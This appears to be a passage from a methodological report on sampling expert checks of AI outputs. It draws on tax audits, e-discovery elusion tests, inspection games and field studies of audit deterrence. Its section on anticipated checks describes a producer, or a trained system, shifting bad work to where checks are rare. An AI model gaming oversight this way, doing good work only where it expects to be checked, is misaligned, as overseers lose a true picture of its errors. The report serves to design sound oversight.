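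Expert checks leave the same gap, because only checked outputs have a verdict. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a loop in which a model scores each case, the decision-maker sees the outcome only if the score passes a threshold, and the model then retrains on those outcomes. An automatic judge that retrains only on targeted checks is in the same loop. The errors it scores as low-risk never enter its training data, yet it looks reliable because experts keep finding errors in the outputs it flags.

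Weighting the results can correct for selection if the planner knows everything that influenced which outputs were checked. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that the correction fails if the choice also depended on something nobody recorded, such as an expert's hunch about a customer. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that even complete records often aren't enough. For example, if nobody ever checks a certain kind of output, there are no verdicts to weight. The paper proposes filling some of the gaps using the consistency of past expert decisions, but this presumably copies any mistake the experts share. Random checks avoid both problems because the planner sets every output's chance of being checked and can keep all those chances above zero.

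### Two kinds of tax audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits people both to collect unpaid tax and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time. It has traditionally used separate audits for the two purposes.

The research audits are a stratified random sample. Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure* reports that the programme began in 2001 and that its first round, the first such study since 1988, covered about 46,000 returns. The programme later took about 15,000 returns a year, which auditors examined almost line by line. The operational audits are narrower and go to returns that a risk model flags. The IRS trained this model only on the research audits, which avoids selective labels but forgoes anything the model could learn from the operational audits.

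Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both find errors and measure them. The team, which included IRS staff, treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population with every result already known. Each simulated year had more than 10,000 returns and a budget of 600 audits. A model used 500 facts from each return to predict how much extra tax an audit would find. Results arrived a year late, so every method began with two years of random audits. The researchers repeated the test on 20 subsets of the data.

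In the table, bias is the average percentage difference between the estimated and true average underpayment, ignoring its sign. Spread is the standard deviation of that difference across subsets. Typical error is the root mean square of the difference, which combines bias and spread. "Model" means the estimate came from predictions for all returns.

| Choice of audits | Source of estimate | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Typical error |
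|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | Random audits | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 13.1% |
| Highest predictions (greedy) | Model | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| 10% random, rest greedy | Model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| 10% random, rest greedy | Random audits | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| Bin sampling, version 1 | Weighted audits | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 34.2% |
| Bin sampling, version 2 | Weighted audits | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 26.8% |

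Greedy selection found more than three times as much tax as random selection, but its population estimate was off by 16.4% on average. Adaptive bin sampling, the researchers' own method, gives an unbiased estimate by design and found nearly as much tax as greedy selection. The differences between the targeted methods were within the margin of error.

But the unbiased estimates varied so much that they were usually further from the truth than the greedy ones. Making 10% of the audits random and using a model for the estimate gave the smallest typical error. This comparison favoured the model, which learned from earlier years, while bin sampling used only the current year's audits. Henderson and colleagues still favour bin sampling because US guidance required such estimates to be unbiased, and a model's estimates aren't guaranteed to be. A planner who only needs the estimate to be close could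 reasonably prefer the 10% mixture.

They also tried auditing returns where the model was unsure and the underpayment might be large. This found $40.7M to $42.4M, but the bias was still more than 15%, so exploring where a model is uncertain doesn't replace random audits.

### How bin sampling works

The method combines a greedy choice with a random one:

1. A model predicts the result of auditing each return.
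2. The auditor takes the returns with the highest predictions. In both versions in the table, these used 480 of the 600 audits.
3. A formula turns each prediction into a score, such as exp(αr), where r is the prediction rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A large α strongly favours high predictions, while an α near zero treats all returns almost alike.
4. A program sorts the returns into bins with similar scores. Each bin must hold at least as many returns as there are audits left.
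5. Each bin gets a probability in proportion to its average score, subject to a minimum.
6. For each remaining audit, a computer draws a bin using these probabilities and then picks a return at random from that bin.

If m audits remain after step 2, and a bin has probability b and holds N returns, each return in it has an inclusion probability of

π = m × b / N.

Suppose 120 audits remain. If each audit has a 50% probability of going to a bin of 1,000 returns, each return in that bin has about a 6% chance of being audited, so an audited return represents about 17 returns. If the probability is 10% for a bin of 4,000, each return has about a 0.3% chance, and an audited return represents about 333. Inverse-probability weighting uses these chances to estimate the population average, while each of the 480 greedy choices represents only itself. The minimum in step 5 prevents extreme weights.

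The probabilities stay fixed during each year's draw because changing them after every pick would make the inclusion probabilities very hard to calculate. Once the results arrive, the model retrains on all the audits and the process repeats.

Bin sampling also beat a plain random share of the same size. With 20% of audits chosen at random and the rest greedily, the simulation found $38.7M in tax, and estimates from the random audits had a spread of 29.9%. Version 2 of bin sampling, which also chose 20% of its audits at random, found $40.5M with a spread of 24.5%. Its random audits found more tax because they still favoured returns that were likely to be wrong.

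### What the IRS did next

The IRS has since moved towards a mixed design. It had already cut the research sample to about 4,000 returns for tax year 2017, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For tax year 2021, the IRS chose 1,500 returns at random from groups it defined with the help of an AI model, and another 2,500 with a high predicted tax change. Any return could be chosen for the random part, which the IRS designed to detect new kinds of underpayment.

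IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the tax gap estimate less certain. Cutting the number of random audits from about 14,000 to 1,500 would triple the standard error if the design otherwise stayed the same. Estimates for small groups also become less certain. The sample once included more than 2,500 returns claiming a tax credit for low-income workers, and now has fewer than 500 a year. The IRS hopes to make up for the smaller sample by adding data from operational audits, but it would have to correct for how it selected those audits.

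The agency adopted the new design before evaluating it. It wrote an evaluation plan in October 2024, but GAO still rated the plan incomplete in 2025.

### Splitting the 200 checks

In the running example, the planner can get most of both benefits by choosing at random inside the targeted group. Suppose 150 checks go to randomly chosen outputs in B, 40 to A and 10 to C. The expected harm averted is

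150 × 1.0 + 40 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.4 = 158 units.

The standard error of the estimated error rate is

√(0.80² × 0.0099/40 + 0.15² × 0.09/150 + 0.05² × 0.24/10) = 1.52 percentage points.

A uniform sample prevents 50 units of harm and gives a standard error of 1.43 points. The split prevents three times as much harm and is nearly as precise.

This works because each check in B may catch an error and also represents ten outputs in B. If the experts instead checked the 150 outputs at the top of B's queue and spread the other 50 checks uniformly at random over the population, they would avert about 162 units. But only the 50 random checks could support an estimate for the outputs nobody had read, and its standard error would be about 2.9 points. Even with ideal Neyman quotas for those 50 checks, the standard error would be 2.1 points.

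The table shows other splits:

| Checks in A/B/C | Harm averted | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0/200/0 | 200 | No estimate |
| 15/180/5 | 184 | 2.35 |
| 40/150/10 | 158 | 1.52 |
| 46/140/14 | 150 | 1.40 |
| 75/100/25 | 118 | 1.13 |
| 107/60/33 (Neyman) | 84 | 1.05 |
| Uniform sample | 50 | 1.43 |

The 46/140/14 split beats the uniform sample on both measures. Early reductions in the standard error sacrifice much less harm averted per point than later ones. Moving from 15/180/5 to 40/150/10 averts 26 fewer units of harm and lowers the standard error by 0.83 points, but moving from 75/100/25 to the Neyman quotas averts 34 fewer units and lowers it by only 0.08 points. Henderson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the tax data, where giving up some revenue to halve the variance seemed worthwhile but going much further did not.

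Selecting outputs at random within B doesn't reduce the expected number of errors found here, because every output in B has the same priority. If the judge can distinguish riskier outputs within B, the planner can give those a higher chance of being checked and weight the results, as in bin sampling.

The 40/150/10 split is weakest in A, where 40 checks usually find no errors, as in the pilot example. When they find none, the standard error appears to be about 0.9 points instead of 1.52, so a planner who reports the overall rate should add that A's rate could be as high as 7%.

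### Sampling what the search discarded

Lawyers have a similar problem when they must hand over all the documents the other side in a lawsuit has requested. Software ranks the documents, reviewers read from the top until few relevant ones appear, and nobody reads the rest. An elusion test estimates how much the search missed by having reviewers read a random sample of the unread documents. The elusion rate is the share of unread documents that are relevant.

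Lawyers often use a sample of 2,399 documents, which estimates the rate of relevant documents to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this number "an odd fixation" of the field. A margin of two points can be far too coarse when many documents have been discarded. In a 2023 US case described by the law firm Sidley Austin, a sample of almost 2,400 contained two relevant documents, or 0.08%. That rate implies about 530 missed documents among the roughly 660,000 discarded, with an exact 95% interval of about 70 to 2,000.

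A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of what it was meant to find. The share it does find is called recall. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, a search of a million documents correctly finds 55,000 relevant ones and discards 900,000, of which 5% are relevant. It has therefore missed 45,000 relevant documents, and its recall is only 55%. Similarly, if experts in the running example checked every output in B and nothing else, the unchecked outputs would have an elusion rate of 3.3%, but the experts would have missed 65% of the errors.

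An elusion test also can't find mistakes outside the discard pile. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a study of 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. Twenty-four reviewers worked with software that learned from their decisions. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a sample of the discarded documents contained no relevant ones, so the standard calculation put recall at 100%. A more senior expert then read 1,000 random documents from the whole collection and marked 73 as relevant, of which the review had found only 64%.

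Reviewers had read most of the missing documents and marked them irrelevant, and the software had learned from those decisions. These documents weren't in the discard pile, so checking that pile alone could not have revealed the problem. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the software had identified 97.2% of the documents the expert considered relevant. They attribute much of the gap to disagreement, since the expert also rejected 61% of the documents that the reviewers had accepted. The 64% is also imprecise (95% interval 52% to 75%) because the sample contained only 73 relevant documents.

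*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem when barristers reviewed 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit. On one group of requests, an elusion test put recall at 94%, while a sample that also covered the documents reviewers had read put it at 65%. On another, the figures were 91% and 55%, according to an article by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, titled *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Two of the researchers had developed a competitor to the software they tested this way, but courts have raised similar concerns, and in at least three US cases they required samples from the accepted, rejected and unread documents.

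For AI outputs, the 50 checks in A and C already serve as an elusion test for a search aimed at B. The planner can complete the test by having a second expert recheck a random sample of the outputs the first expert approved or rejected.

### How large the random share should be

"Exploration" is the term in research on sequential decisions for checks made to learn something rather than to catch a likely error. In the tax simulation, making 10% of the audits random cut the bias of the model's estimate from 16.4% to 6.1% and reduced the tax found by about 5%. Making 20% of them random reduced the tax found by 11%, and making 40% random reduced it by 24%. But precision depends on the number of random checks rather than their share, and 10% of a budget of 200 checks is only 20 checks.

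It's better to start from the error rate that the planner must not miss in the untargeted outputs. As with clean samples, a 95% chance of finding at least one error takes 19 random checks if the rate is 15%. It takes 59 checks, about 30% of the budget, if the rate is 5%, and 299, more than the whole budget, if the rate is 1%.

A larger share of checks should be random when the model is new or its tasks have changed, because the old verdicts may no longer show where the errors are. The share should also be larger when the risk score is weak, because targeted checks then have less of an advantage over random ones. In the running example, a targeted check averts 1.0 unit of harm and a uniform random one averts 0.25, a difference of 0.75 units. If the judge were so poor that a targeted check averted only 0.4 units, the difference would fall to 0.15.

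The share of random checks can fall once their results have repeatedly matched the judge's predictions, but it shouldn't fall to zero. Greedy selection did find the most tax in the simulation, even though it made no random audits after the first two years. Henderson and colleagues think this happened because results were so hard to predict that greedy selection picked many ordinary returns anyway. They warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough with a larger population and budget.

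Critics of random tax audits argue that they burden honest people and ignore known trouble spots. In the simulation, 53.1% of random audits found less than $200 of unpaid tax, compared with 36.5% of greedy ones. This is a serious objection for taxpayers, who have to spend time on an audit even if they did nothing wrong. For AI outputs, the main burden is on the expert's time, and the planner can calculate how much less harm the checks avert as a result. The 50 checks outside B avert 8 units of harm per batch, 42 fewer than they would have averted in B.

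In return, the planner gets an estimate of the overall error rate, better training data and a warning when the target is wrong. Random checks can also deter people from doing bad work. Targeted results are useful for training too. In the tax simulation, a model trained only on random audits found $1.3M to $6.2M less than one trained on all the audits.

The warning may be the most valuable benefit. In the earlier example, an update raises A's error rate from 1% to 15%. A random sample of 40 checks in A would find three or more errors less than 1% of the time at the old rate, but 95% of the time at the new one. Moving all 200 checks to A would then avert 300 units per batch instead of 200, and withholding A's outputs until someone fixed the fault would avert far more.

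## Checks that the producer of the outputs can anticipate

The allocations so far assume that errors stay where they are, whatever the experts check. This assumption fails when someone who gains from bad work can learn where the checks fall. Suppose a client buys the 10,000 outputs from a contractor, who is supposed to review each one before delivery. If the contractor notices that experts only query outputs in stratum B, it can save money by reviewing B carefully and skipping A. Errors can also shift without anyone intending to cheat. If the developer trains the AI system on the experts' verdicts, and those all come from B, training may correct the errors in B and leave those in A.

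If the producer can anticipate the checks, the error rate in each stratum depends partly on the checking plan, so a plan based on last month's error rates may be out of date as soon as the producer learns of it.

### The inspection game

According to *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), game theorists began to study this problem in the 1960s, when they analysed arms control and disarmament. In an inspection game, an inspector can make only a limited number of checks, and another party may gain by breaking a rule. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) explains that the inspector aims first to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible.

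Let v be the producer's gain from a bad output that passes, P the penalty for one that the inspector detects, and q the chance of detection. Compared with doing the work properly, a bad output earns the producer on average

(1 − q)v − qP = v − q(v + P).

Bad work doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which gives the deterrence condition:

q ≥ v/(v + P).

If a bad output gains the producer 10 units and the penalty is 90, a 10% chance of detection is enough to remove the expected gain. If the penalty is 10, the chance has to be 50%, and with no penalty, detection has to be certain. The chance of detection can be much lower than the chance of a check, because experts may miss bad outputs they read. If they recognise only half of them, the planner needs twice as many checks to reach the same chance of detection.

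The checks also have to be unpredictable. If the planner checks every 50th output, a producer who works out the starting point can do bad work on the other 49 in every 50 without risking a check.

More generally, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always checks a certain output, the producer does it well and the check is wasted. If the inspector then stops checking it, the producer cuts corners and a check becomes worthwhile. In the only stable outcome, both sides choose at random. The inspector checks with probability v/(v + P), which makes the producer's expected gain from cheating zero. If a check costs c and catching a bad output saves a larger amount h, the producer cheats with probability c/h, which makes the expected saving from a check equal to its cost.

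A higher penalty then reduces the number of checks but not the amount of bad work, because P doesn't appear in c/h. An inspector who publicly commits to a rate slightly above v/(v + P) does better, since the producer no longer has a reason to cheat. But the commitment has to be credible. If deterrence works, the checks find no cheating, and a manager who sees a year of clean results may want to cancel the checks.

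### A budget too small to deter everywhere

With a penalty of 90, deterring bad work in every stratum of the running example would take about 955 checks, nearly all of them in A and B. A planner with 200 checks can instead try to minimise the largest gain the producer can expect from one bad output when it knows the chance of a check in each stratum.

For stratum h, that gain is v_h − q_h(v_h + P). If one stratum offers the producer more than the others, the planner can lower the maximum by moving checks there. This stops helping when every checked stratum offers the same gain g, and no unchecked stratum offers more than g. Setting the gain equal to g and solving for q_h gives

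q_h = (v_h − g)/(v_h + P) if v_h is greater than g, and 0 otherwise.

The planner then finds the g at which the quotas, N_h × q_h, add up to the budget. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) covers a more complicated version, in which an inspector divides staff among the facilities of several countries, each pursuing its own interest.

Suppose the producer gains as much from an error as the client loses, and faces no penalty for being caught. A bad output that passes is then worth 10 units to the producer in A or B and 1 unit in C. The rule spreads the 200 checks evenly over the 9,500 outputs in A and B, with about 168 in A and 32 in B, so each output there has a 2.1% chance of being checked. C gets no checks because a bad output there earns the producer at most 1 unit, while one in A or B still earns 9.79 units on average.

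This calculation leaves out past error rates because a producer that chooses where to do bad work can give A any error rate. B's higher past error rate made it the best target for preventing accidental harm, but the two strata need the same protection against deliberate harm.

The protection is thin. A single bad output has a 97.9% chance of passing. The chance that the experts catch at least one of k bad outputs is

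1 − (1 − 0.021)^k,

which first exceeds 50% at about 33 bad outputs and reaches 95% at about 140. Two hundred checks can therefore reveal cheating on a large scale, but they offer almost no defence against one very harmful output.

The table compares four plans. Its figures for harm averted apply when errors are accidental and occur at the usual rates. With 200 checks, the penalty must be at least about 468 units to deter bad work in all three strata.

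| Checks in A/B/C | Harm averted if errors are accidental | Producer's best gain, no penalty | Producer's best gain, penalty of 468 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/200/0 | 200 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 40/150/10 | 158 | 9.95 | 7.61 |
| Uniform sample | 50 | 9.80 | 0.44 |
| 168/32/0 | 49 | 9.79 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, the worst-case plan is a poor choice because it lowers the producer's best gain by only 2% compared with checking B alone, and it averts a quarter as much accidental harm. With a large penalty, the choice of plan matters a great deal. Checking only B leaves the producer free to exploit A, while spreading the checks evenly removes the incentive to exploit either. Moving one check from A to C then brings the last figure in the table close to zero. A uniform sample does nearly as well and requires no guesses about the producer's gains.

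The rule limits what a producer can gain from one bad output, which isn't always the right goal. Suppose the penalty is 90 and the producer is willing to make every output bad. If the 200 checks are spread evenly over A and B, the producer still gains an average of 7.9 units from each bad output, so all 9,500 are bad and the experts catch 200. If the planner instead announces that each output in B and 500 of those in A have a 10% chance of being checked, the producer has no reason to cheat on those 2,000. This prevents ten times as many bad outputs as the even spread catches, but it leaves the rest of A unchecked.

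### What happens when the chance of an audit rises

Field experiments have tested whether people respond to the chance of a check. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen subdistricts, officials told the villages before construction began that an audit was certain.

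To measure theft independently of the audits, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost without theft. In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Estimates of the effect ranged from 4.8 to 8.5 percentage points depending on the statistical model, and not all were statistically significant. When the engineers also counted smaller structures such as culverts, the effect was about nine points in every model.

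The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the visits. Auditors had visited some villages during construction, but the effect there wasn't significantly different from the effect in villages still waiting for their first visit. Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468, so by a simple calculation, the audits saved more than they cost.

So much money still went missing when an audit was certain because punishment was far less likely than the audit itself. Auditors found some irregularity in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly problems like missing receipts or a faulty tender, and auditors very rarely found enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose, and in their villages the estimated share of missing money fell to about 6%.

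Olken suggested that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit at a lower cost. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) reports a Brazilian experiment that raised the chance to 25%. The federal audit agency told the mayors of 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Other municipalities had about a 5% chance of an audit that year. Assuming that every audit exposes and punishes wrongdoing, the deterrence condition implies that a 25% chance deters anyone whose penalty is at least three times the gain, while a 5% chance requires a penalty at least 19 times the gain.

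The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing fell by about ten percentage points, from 18%. The 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 17 points, because the comparison includes only 30 high-risk municipalities and 90 others.

The same threat had no visible effect on public health services. About half of households in both groups said that community health workers visited less often than the required once a month. Zamboni and Litschig attribute the lack of effect to weaker penalties and evidence. An official who rigs a purchase leaves documents behind and can go to prison, whereas a health worker who stays at home can dispute the complaint and at worst loses the job. The threat also made no difference to the fraud that auditors found in a cash-transfer scheme. Such fraud was already rare, possibly because neighbours and local administrators can easily see how many children a family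 has.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) followed more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. People who had been audited also reported more income afterwards.

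An earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts tax evasion at 37% of self-reported income but only 0.3% of income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports. Presumably few people try to hide income that the tax authority already knows about. If a planner can compare AI outputs with a record the producer doesn't control, such as a bank's list of payments, doing so may deter more cheating than extra expert checks would.

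### Where the wrongdoing goes instead

A fall in the kind of wrongdoing that auditors look for doesn't prove that total wrongdoing fell. The Indonesian auditors examined accounts and roads, but not who got the jobs. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road than in other villages, a large increase given that only 30% of households had such work. Olken leans towards thinking that officials gave jobs to relatives as a substitute for theft, though officials under scrutiny may also have wanted workers they could trust.

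Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2021), in *Playing Whac-A-Mole in the Fight against Corruption*, looked for similar shifts in Brazil, where the federal agency has chosen municipalities for audits by lottery since 2003. The auditors follow federal money, mainly in education, health and social services. Water companies in the chosen municipalities employed about 4.5% more people for the same output, and only public companies showed the increase. The paper also describes how importers in the Philippines moved to another method of avoiding duties when a customs reform stopped the one they had been using. In Chile, audits of public purchasing led officials to use fewer open auctions, although the audits were meant to encourage them.

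However, the same researchers found in *Audits and Government Hiring Practices* (Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier, 2022) that audited Brazilian municipalities employed fewer people for a given level of public services and relied more on merit when hiring. They conclude that different types of corruption may rise and fall together. The effect of an audit on what auditors do not check is therefore uncertain.

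Checks can also weaken other safeguards. The Indonesian experiment had also encouraged villagers to attend meetings about the project and send in anonymous comments. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that this encouragement reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not where an audit was coming. If users stop reporting bad AI outputs because they assume that experts are checking them, the checks lose part of their benefit in the same way.

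### Penalties and software

All these experiments involved people who could lose money, a job or an election. Penalising a trained AI model that nobody updates doesn't change its behaviour, so P is effectively zero unless the penalty falls on a person or company that can change the system. For example, a client can withhold payment from a contractor. The deterrence condition then applies to the contractor's decisions about testing and review, but not to the model itself.

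If the checks feed into training, a low score can act as a penalty. Suppose a bad output that passes earns v more reward than a good one, and a bad output that an expert catches earns P less. On average, training then favours good work only if q, the chance that an expert catches a bad output, is above v/(v + P). The same inequality applies to mayors and taxpayers, but the experiments on them can't show how well training would work. A system might learn to do good work in general, or only on the kinds of task where checks are common. To find out, the planner also has to check the kinds of task where checks are rare.

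Proposals for running AI models that are not trusted also assume a fixed budget of human audits.

Even if checks deter nothing, the client can use them to detect a bad system and withdraw it before it does more damage. The relevant measure is then how many bad outputs pass before the first detection, which averages about 47 if experts check 2.1% of outputs at random.

### How much of the rule to publish

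An organisation needs to hide its selection rule only if the producer could exploit it. The worst-case quotas already assume that the producer knows every stratum's chance of a check, so publishing them doesn't weaken the protection they give. Only the result of the draw has to stay secret, and only until the outputs are final. A plan that checks only B does have to be hidden, because it stops protecting A once the producer knows that A is never checked.

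That secret is hard to keep. If the producer can tell when an expert has queried an output, then after 150 outputs in A without a query it can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a check there is below 2%. Staff can also leak the rule, which removes the protection all at once.

Secrecy also makes the checks less accountable. A contractor who suspects unfair targeting can't challenge an undisclosed rule, and an outsider can't verify an estimated error rate without knowing each output's probability of being checked. But publishing the details of a risk score may let a producer adjust bad outputs until they look safe.

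In Brazil's audit programme, the agency draws municipalities with the national lottery's machines, invites the press and political parties to watch, and publishes its findings. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. So audits can deter corruption even when the selection rule is public, although the comparison doesn't show whether a secret rule would have worked better.

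Publicising the chance of an audit can strengthen or weaken deterrence. Mayors in Brazil couldn't calculate their risk exactly because the number of audit lotteries varied from one to seven a year. When Avis and colleagues simulated giving every municipality information about audits of its neighbours, corruption changed little, since some mayors would learn that the risk was higher than they had thought and others that it was lower. An organisation that checks 2% of outputs might therefore lose some deterrence by disclosing that rate if its contractors had assumed it was 10%, though it can't count on them to keep overestimating.

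A reasonable compromise is to publish the strata, the minimum chance of a check in each and the penalty for bad work. The organisation should draw the sample only after the producer has delivered the outputs, and release the random seed afterwards. It can keep the risk scores private as long as an independent auditor can inspect them and confirm that the experts checked the sampled outputs.

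## The expert's own errors

Experts miss errors and sometimes object to sound work, though this report has so far treated their verdicts as correct. How checks are allocated can change how often experts make either mistake.

### Correcting the reported error rate

An expert's sensitivity (Se) is the share of wrong outputs that the expert flags as wrong. Specificity (Sp) is the share of sound outputs that the expert passes. If the true error rate is p, the expert reports a rate of

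r = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

The first term covers the errors the expert catches, and the rest are false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. It fails when Se and Sp add up to 1, because the expert then flags wrong and sound outputs at the same rate (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*).

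Suppose the expert in the running example catches 80% of errors and clears 98% of sound outputs:

| Stratum | True error rate | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2.8% |
| B | 10% | 9.8% |
| C | 40% | 33.2% |
| All | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The reported error rate is too high where errors are rare and too low where they are common. In A, about seven in ten of the outputs the expert flags are correct.

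The correction removes this bias but makes the estimate less precise, because it divides the standard error of the reported rate by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.78 here. With a uniform sample of 200, the standard error is 2.04 percentage points, compared with 1.43 if the expert made no errors, so the 200 checks give the same precision as about 99 perfect ones. False alarms also make outcomes in A more variable, which raises A's Neyman quota from 107 to about 132.

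The corrected rate in a single stratum can be negative. With 107 checks in A, this happens about 43% of the time. The planner should keep the negative number when adding up the strata, since replacing it with zero would make the overall estimate too high on average.

All this assumes that the planner knows how accurate the expert is. When errors are rare, a wrong value for specificity matters far more than a wrong value for sensitivity. If the planner assumes a specificity of 97% when it is really 98%, the corrected rate falls from 4.3% to 3.1%. Assuming a sensitivity of 70% when it is really 80% raises the rate only from 4.3% to 4.9%.

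Edwards and colleagues give an example from an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In an earlier study, a rapid test commonly used in the region was positive for 208 of 221 infected people and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for the test's errors gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the test's specificity from only 32 people.

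A planner can avoid much of this problem by having a second expert read the flagged outputs. With 200 checks, experts could read 190 outputs and use the rest to recheck the ten or so they flagged. Only outputs flagged both times would count as errors. If the second expert is as accurate as the first and reads independently, specificity rises to 99.96% and sensitivity falls to 64%. The standard error drops to 1.87 points, and the result hardly depends on the exact false-alarm rate.

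Confirming the expert's flags is close to essential for certification. An expert with 98% specificity would flag about four of 200 sound outputs, so a plan that allows no errors would reject a perfect population 98% of the time. Missed errors also weaken the guarantee. At 80% sensitivity, 200 clean checks rule out error rates above 1.9%, compared with 1.5% if the expert caught every error.

One pair of accuracy figures may not suit every stratum. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a paper on detecting machine faults from vibrations, applies the correction separately to each group of recordings. It assumes that reviewers wrongly confirm 5–10% of harmless recordings in easy groups and 15–30% in a difficult one. In a blind test on the hardest cases, reviewers wrongly confirmed 57.9% of harmless recordings.

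### A second reading or a new output

An expert who misses a fifth of errors leaves some in the outputs they pass. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula for the chance that a negative test result is right. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that a passed output is still wrong:

(1 − Se)p / [(1 − Se)p + Sp(1 − p)].

In B this is 2.2%. A second reading catches 80% of those errors, each worth 10 units of harm, so it averts 0.18 units on average. The table compares this with first readings, assuming that the readers' errors are independent:

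| Stratum | Harm averted by a first reading | Harm averted by rereading a passed output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.10 |

If the aim is to prevent harm, all 200 checks should still be first readings of outputs in B. With several thousand checks, the experts would reread the outputs they had approved in B and C before reading any in A.

Second readings make sense much earlier for outputs that could do exceptional harm. Four of the 40 large payments in A contain an error that would do 200 units of harm. A first reading of a large payment averts 16 units on average. Rereading one that the first expert passed averts 3.5, over four times as much as a first reading in B.

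Routine double reading is a poor use of checks for estimating the error rate. Reading 100 outputs twice gives a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points if an error counts only when both experts flag it, and 2.9 if one flag is enough. Both are larger than the standard error from reading 200 outputs once.

### When readers share blind spots

These figures are too optimistic if both readers miss the same errors. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tested whether people miss the same things twice. Participants searched for a T among Ls and saw each display twice in a session. The share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates if misses are random, and the smaller of the two rates if misses depend entirely on the display.

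With clear letters on a plain background, the misses were almost entirely random, so a second look would catch most of them. On a noisy background that resembled a mammogram, some misses were random, but people tended to miss the faintest letters on both looks.

The same comparison gives a formula for the share of targets that a searcher will never find:

d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂).

P₁ and P₂ are the two miss rates, and P₁₂ is the share of errors missed both times. If two experts each miss 20% of known errors and both miss the same 4%, as independence predicts, d is zero. If both miss the same 11%, d is about 10%, so half of each expert's misses are errors that neither will find. A second reading in B then averts 0.10 units instead of 0.18, barely more than a first reading in A.

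The evidence on whether a second reader catches what the first missed is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites research in which double reading reduced misses. A planner who wants second readings should therefore measure how often two experts miss the same known errors. If the overlap is large, a reader with different training, or a different method such as running the code, will probably help more than another similar expert.

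Sending difficult items to more people also helps less if those people share blind spots. In *Budget-Optimized Crowdworker Allocation*, Lai, Ishwar and Betke (2026) use only an item's difficulty, and no record of individual workers, to calculate how many people should label it. Harder items get more workers. The method did better than a leading commercial optimiser at allocating workers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but these were simulations in which a machine-learning system stood in for the workers. Real people might agree on a wrong answer to a hard question, in which case paying more of them would mainly add false confidence.

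### People miss rare errors more often

An expert's sensitivity depends partly on how often errors turn up. In the experiment that first drew attention to this, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to Kunar and colleagues. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

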